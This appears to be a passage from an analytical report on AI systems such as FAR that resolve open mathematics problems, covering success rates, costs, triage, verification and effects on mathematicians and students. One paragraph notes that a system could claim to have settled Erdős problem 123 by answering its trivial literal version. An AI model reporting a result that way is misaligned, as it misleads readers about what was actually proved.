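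A problem's difficulty is hard to separate from how much attention it has received. Many of the OEIS conjectures may have had no attention since they were posed, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the OEIS conjectures. Specialists have worked on most of Bloom's 68 problems for decades. The wider Erdős list contains both neglected and well-studied problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A question in a new combinatorics paper may have had attention only from its author, who might have spent anywhere from an afternoon to a year on it.

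The rates also depend on how problems are selected. Gemini selected conjectures that seemed suitable for automated proof, which should raise its rate. Bloom chose the most difficult and interesting ones, which lowers his. On Left to Solve, users can choose from a list of "quickest wins". FAR and Bolzano attempt whatever their extraction agents find, so their totals may include misquoted problems that are easier or harder than the originals.

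Someone also has to decide what each problem means. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously. Problem 123, for example, concerns numbers made by multiplying powers of three whole numbers a, b and c, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of different numbers of this kind, none of which divides another. As written, the problem allows a, b and c all to equal 1, in which case the only number of this kind is 1 and the answer is no. In *Star Fleet Math*, Snyder presents an AI-written Lean proof that the answer is yes if all three are greater than 1. A system that answered no to the literal version could also report that it had settled problem 123.

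"Solved" means something different in almost every row of the first table. For FrontierMath Erdős, it means a Lean proof, found for at most $300, of a statement that Bloom chose or reviewed. Most of Bolzano's count consists of estimates. OpenAI's 372 results include special cases. FAR's 77 exclude correct answers that were judged too minor during triage.

The comparison between AlphaProof Nexus and the models in *OEIS Open* is more informative because both were given the same 492 conjectures and similar rules for checking. A similar test for FAR and Bolzano would give both systems the same papers, models and budget. Specialists would then read a random sample of proofs from each without knowing which system produced them.

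### What a resolution costs

The lowest reported costs usually leave out failed attempts. *OEIS Open* gives an average cost of $10 per conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved, counting only the successful attempts. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the failures cost $17,250. With the successes included, the total would be about $18,700, or $127 per conjecture resolved.

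The gap is much wider on harder problems. GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the main FrontierMath Erdős test cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per success. All the attempts together, with their larger budgets, cost more than $220,000 for five resolutions, or more than $44,000 each.

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's October release took $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $10,800 with failures included. OpenAI said that the most famous of them, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure, so that one may have cost far more.

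FAR's own costs are unknown, but a rough estimate based on the prices that Jenne and colleagues paid puts all its attempts at $4,600, or about $60 per recommended result. This low figure does not include checking the prose proofs. If a specialist spent one day on each of the 77 results at $500 a day, checking would cost $38,500, more than eight times as much as the attempts. The price of a Lean proof already includes much of the checking, although someone still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

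### What newer models would change

FAR's pilot reflects what models could do in mid-2026 or earlier, and the tests above suggest that progress since then has been uneven. On OEIS Open Lite, the two newest models scored 43% and 44%, only a few percentage points above the previous generation. The change is clearer on Bloom's harder problems, where GPT-5.5 resolved none and GPT-6 Astra resolved two. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

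A new run of FAR would therefore probably settle some of the 3,667 problems for which the pilot produced no answer presented as new. The gain might be largest among the difficult problems, which are also more likely to interest mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra Pro's 11 proofs in the experiment by Jenne and colleagues support this expectation, since older models had already failed on those conjectures.

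More answers would also make triage harder. Suppose a newer model doubled the share of attempts that produced an answer, from 22% to 44%, and AI review still accepted 57% of the answers. FAR would have almost 1,200 accepted resolutions and would have to leave out 93% of them, instead of 87%, to recommend only 77. Mistakes in judging which results are interesting would then matter more.

Newer models also make lists of open problems go out of date faster. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on the Erdős website changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some had been solved years earlier. OpenAI's release covered 372 problems in one day. A problem's status could change between the start of a FAR run and the time anyone reads the results, so it would make sense to check the status again just before recommending the results.

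### What FAR does that the others don't

FAR differs from the other systems most in its triage. The Lean-based systems count any proof that passes the checker, even if the result is trivial. Bolzano screens its outputs mainly for correctness and for whether they answer the source question. Its audit can also assign a priority for human review, but the developers still selected 485 outputs for people to assess. FAR attempted more problems but recommended fewer than a sixth as many results.

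FAR also starts from less human input than most of the others. Bolzano's developers chose conferences, a workshop and two categories of new papers, while FAR takes the name of a research area and selects the papers itself. AutoMath can run with equally little guidance, but its success rate can't be determined without published totals. FAR's counts after each step, from 51,110 papers to 77 results, show where most of the material drops out.

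There is stronger evidence that the other systems' results are correct. AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős have Lean proofs, and Bolzano has four confirmations from the people who posed the questions. FAR's developers could use both methods. With a budget of $300 per result, trying to formalize all 77 results on FAR's short list in Lean would cost about $23,000, and trying all 598 resolutions that passed AI review would cost about $179,000. It would also be manageable to write to the mathematicians whose papers contain the 77 conjectures, and many of them could judge a proof of their own conjecture faster than anyone else.

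## Does this way of choosing problems help mathematicians?

FAR can save mathematicians a lot of searching and reading if they want answers to the kinds of questions it can settle. Model reasoning and expert attention are scarce, so its developers want an expert to name only a research direction and then read 77 results instead of sifting through 4,717 problems. Adrien notes that human specialists still make the final judgment on each proof.

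### The reading time that FAR saves

Suppose a mathematician did all of FAR's work by hand except for solving the problems. The times per item in this table are assumptions, and a working day has eight hours.

| Task | Items | Time per item | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out the combinatorics papers | 51,110 | 1 minute | 106 |
| Looking for open problems in them | 5,245 | 20 minutes | 219 |
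| Checking whether each problem is still open | 6,453 | 30 minutes | 403 |
| Checking the proposed answers | 1,050 | 8 hours | 1,050 |
| Reading only FAR's recommendations | 77 | 8 hours | 77 |

The first four tasks add up to 1,778 days, or about eight years of work. Reading the 77 recommendations takes about four months. More than half of the saving comes from the 973 answers that nobody has to read, so the saving depends on whether AI review and triage set aside the right ones.

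The estimate of eight hours per proof may be too high or too low. At two hours each, checking the 77 results would take about 19 eight-hour days. Formal refereeing takes many more people. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of First Proof, 30 expert referees assessed 39 submissions for novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. At that ratio, FAR's 77 results would need about 59 referees.

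Without FAR, nobody would have spent eight years on this work. A mathematician who needs an answer usually reads a few papers and asks a colleague. The pilot created up to four months of extra reading, which is a good use of time only if the results are worth more than what the readers would otherwise have done. The people most likely to benefit are those who posed the questions and anyone whose current work depends on the answers.

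### Problems that few people have tried

A problem in a paper may be open only because hardly anyone has worked on it. FAR might then be finding answers that a specialist could have found in an afternoon. According to the blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, language models have a good chance of spotting an easy argument that people missed because a problem got little attention. The post adds that AI arguments that seem clever at first often turn out to have precedents.

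Some of the problems in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* have had little time to attract attention. Of the 329 open-problem records with a date, 36 concern problems posed in 2026. The survey ended on 20 August that year, so mathematicians had less than eight months to try them.

AI has also solved problems that many people had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom single out numbers 90, 146 and 183 on the Erdős list, each of which had been the subject of many papers. FAR answered a 1977 question of Erdős and Straus, but we can't tell from its age alone how many people had worked on it.

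The objection is probably right about many of FAR's results, but it is more a reason to doubt them as a measure of AI's ability than to doubt their usefulness. An easy answer can still save a month for someone who needs it and doesn't know it is easy. No one can reliably tell in advance which problems are easy. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Cheap attempts on thousands of problems are a reasonable way to find such cases. It would help readers if the system also reported how many later papers discuss each problem, as a rough guide to how much attention it has had.

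### Questions that nobody has written down

Finding a good question can be harder than answering it, and FAR takes all of its questions from existing papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a library, imagined by the mathematician Daniel Litt, that contains every possible proof. Visitors could read any of the books but never create a new proof. Litt thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get to work immediately. With nothing left to prove, they would have to spend much of that work deciding what to look up.

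A question can matter more than its answer. For example, a cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base also gives 2, since 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Someone might conjecture that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every solid with flat faces. A square picture frame made of four pieces with diagonal joints is a counterexample, because 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A system like FAR could find the frame, report a disproof and move on to the next problem. A mathematician might ask what the sum measures. The answer involves holes, and pursuing it leads to homology, a general method for describing them.

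*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) presents an AI system that rediscovered homology, a concept mathematicians have known for more than a century. The paper notes that there was still little evidence that AI could pose interesting new questions. The disclosures in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* also suggest that AI contributes far more to answering questions than to posing them. Among the 1,712 papers that made substantive use of AI, 1,225 used it to construct proofs and only 146 to formulate problems. The number of papers with substantive use rose from 73 in March to 632 in the first 20 days of August, but the monthly share that used AI to formulate problems stayed between 7% and 12%.

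Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, compares AI tools to high-speed trains, which carry a mathematician farther but "do not choose the destination". FAR does choose problems, though only within the area the user picks. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns that researchers may come to favor questions because they suit automation, whatever experts think of their deeper significance. FAR's triage considers how interesting a result is, but only among the problems that the models could solve.

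One reply is that FAR's questions reflect human judgment, since a mathematician thought each one worth writing down. Another is that answers to old questions can lead to new research. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers took only a week to adapt the main technique from OpenAI's solution of Erdős's unit distance problem and disprove another major conjecture. But the unit distance problem was famous, and most of FAR's results probably won't have such consequences.

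In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, doubts that technology companies could impose their own priorities on mathematics. He argues that money can't persuade mathematicians to find a dull result interesting. Mathematicians tend to respond to a new AI result by pointing out what it doesn't do, and the companies then try to do that. This is more reassuring about famous problems, which experts discuss in public, than about a list of 77 results that few people will ever compare with the questions FAR couldn't answer.

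### The load on reviewers and students

FAR could also make existing shortages worse. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counted 3,382 combinatorics papers in 173 days, or about 20 a day. If FAR's developers had turned all 598 accepted resolutions into separate papers, they would have added a month's worth of submissions to the field, while the 77 recommended results would have added about four days' worth. OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October, reported by TechSpot, equals almost four days of submissions across all of mathematics.

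Triage is therefore a large part of the reply to this objection, but people still have to read even a short list carefully. The Leiden Declaration warns that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts growing pressure on the review system. Gowers thinks this had become less of a problem by the summer of 2026, partly because the best models made fewer things up and partly because AI had become better at translating proofs into Lean. He had just used Harmonic's Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper without knowing any Lean.

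The effect on students is harder to offset. A question at the end of a recent paper can be a good first project for a doctoral student because it is new and clearly stated and may need only known methods. The same qualities make it suitable for FAR. If one in ten of the 598 problems would have made a good student project, a single run of FAR answered about 60 such problems.

In Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, François Charles, head of the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, is optimistic about the science but thinks it is legitimate to worry about how AI is changing doctoral study and entry into the profession. In the same article, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat worries that young people will see researchers being replaced and ask why they should bother.

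Students also learn from small problems how to recognize important ones. Gowers worries most about losing this kind of expertise. If AI discourages people from training for years, the literature could grow enormously over a decade or two while hardly anyone understands it. Litt expects to do better work with AI tools, but also sees "a chance" that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

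Before publishing an answer, FAR's developers could ask the person who posed the problem whether a student is working on it. Zámečník and colleagues already contact people who posed problems to have some results checked. A supervisor could also run a system like FAR on a proposed thesis topic and choose another topic if it finds an answer quickly. This may not protect the student for long, because a doctorate takes years and a new model may appear within months.

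### What mathematicians have proposed

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop placing the most value on being first to prove a result, particularly when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. It proposes more credit for other contributions, including new questions and conjectures, clear exposition, and rewriting AI-generated proofs of significant results so that people can read them.

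A system like FAR depends on authors continuing to publish open questions. If AI answers these within weeks, an author may prefer to save a good one for a student and leave it out of the paper. The summit report suggests that departments consider letting job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. More credit for published questions would give authors a reason to keep sharing them, even if someone else's AI system finds the answers.

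The participants also want connected, curated repositories of mathematics, and they list collections of AI-generated results as one new way to share research. FAR's 521 accepted but unrecommended resolutions would fit well in such a collection. Specialists could search it when they needed a particular result, and nobody would have to referee all 521 in advance. Each entry would need a label showing whether a person had checked it.

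Harvard CMSA sets a higher standard for papers. The authors should together understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if AI or Lean has checked them. FAR's authors have read 15 of the 77 results, so someone would have to study the other 62 before they could become papers under this rule.

The report puts students and early-career mathematicians at the center of its plans for training and funding. It also recommends keeping opportunities to contribute without AI, and valuing what people learn from finding their own proofs even if an AI system produces the same result. Guo, by contrast, would evaluate a paper as a human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. If a student spent a year proving a conjecture that FAR can settle for a few dollars, the Harvard proposals would recognize the expertise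 gained. Guo's rule would give credit for a useful new concept or reformulation, but not for the proof itself.

Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge the mathematics regardless of how much of it came from AI. But hiring and prize committees have long treated publication in prestigious journals as a sign of a person's ability, and Baker asks who will assess the human contribution if journals don't.

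The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the previous September. Its recommendations on disclosure, responsibility and authors' rights all bear on FAR:

- Authors should disclose the tools and computing resources they used. For FAR, this would ideally cover which model performed each step and what the whole run cost.
- Human authors alone are responsible for correctness and for citing earlier work. If an automated search misses an earlier solution, as FAR's did, the authors have to answer for the omission.
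- Developers should not train AI on an author's work without consent. This rule covers the training of FAR's models, but it doesn't directly address what FAR itself does, which is to read a paper and try to answer its questions.

Gowers attended the workshop and agrees with most of the recommendations, but didn't sign because parts of the text seemed too confident, including the claim that credit and responsibility must always belong to humans. In a thought experiment close to FAR, Gowers imagines AI that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds and puts the solutions into Lean. There would be no human discoverer to credit, and Gowers isn't sure this would be a reason to resist such a future. Most of the credit should then go to whoever understands a solution and explains it to others.

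Gowers also questions the demand for consent. Mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their papers, so an objection to machines doing the same needs a further reason, such as concern about what more capable AI might do. The Declaration also insists on peer-reviewed publication, but Gowers would welcome the end of the current journal system if the number of AI papers made it unsustainable, provided that a better way of organizing the results replaced it.

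Japan Today reported in October that the Simons Foundation had announced a $15 million program, co-funded by OpenAI and Anthropic, for workshops to assess AI results and set standards for AI use. At $500 a day, that sum would pay for 30,000 days of reading, almost 400 times what FAR's 77 results would need if each took a day. Finding enough specialists with the time to read them would be harder than finding the money.

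### Would the pilot carry over to other fields?

Combinatorics may be one of the best fields for a system like FAR. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, it is the most common field both among the 717 open-problem records and among papers with substantive AI use. The figures below cover a selection of fields.

| Field | Papers | Papers with substantive AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 40 | 13.1% |
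| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 135 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 95 | 6.5% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 42 | 1.9% |

Combinatorics accounts for 10% of the papers but 23% of those with substantive AI use. The field of partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and fluid flow, has almost as many papers but only a sixth as many with substantive AI use, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. These figures cover only the AI use that authors disclosed and don't measure how often AI succeeded when they tried it. Mathematicians in some fields may be slower to adopt AI or less willing to mention it.

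There are also mathematical reasons to expect differences between fields. As The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out, someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until something works. In combinatorics, the counterexample may be a graph with a few dozen points, which a computer can check quickly. In differential equations, it may be a function that behaves badly at a single instant, and showing that it does may take a long proof. But easy counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, because *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists 510 problem records as fully resolved, of which 329 are proofs and 181 are disproofs.

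AI's successes extend well beyond combinatorics. Only 23 of the survey's 50 earliest resolved problems have combinatorics among their listed subjects, and the others include problems in functional analysis, differential geometry and logic. OpenAI's ten results from August include the first construction of a non-sofic group, which Gowers, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, describes as one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Still, Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do "a lot better at certain types of maths than others". The survey also cites *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), in which Avigad, one of FAR's authors, observes that automated reasoning has done particularly well in combinatorics, algebra, number theory and discrete geometry.

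FAR would therefore probably work in number theory or discrete geometry with modest changes, though its yield might differ. In fields such as partial differential equations, extracting problems could be the first difficulty, because a problem may depend on several pages of assumptions about the equation and the space containing its solutions. Proofs may also be longer, which would slow both AI review and human reading. If each result took three days to read instead of one, 77 recommendations would take a year. FAR's developers would also need more outside help to judge results so far from their own specialties.
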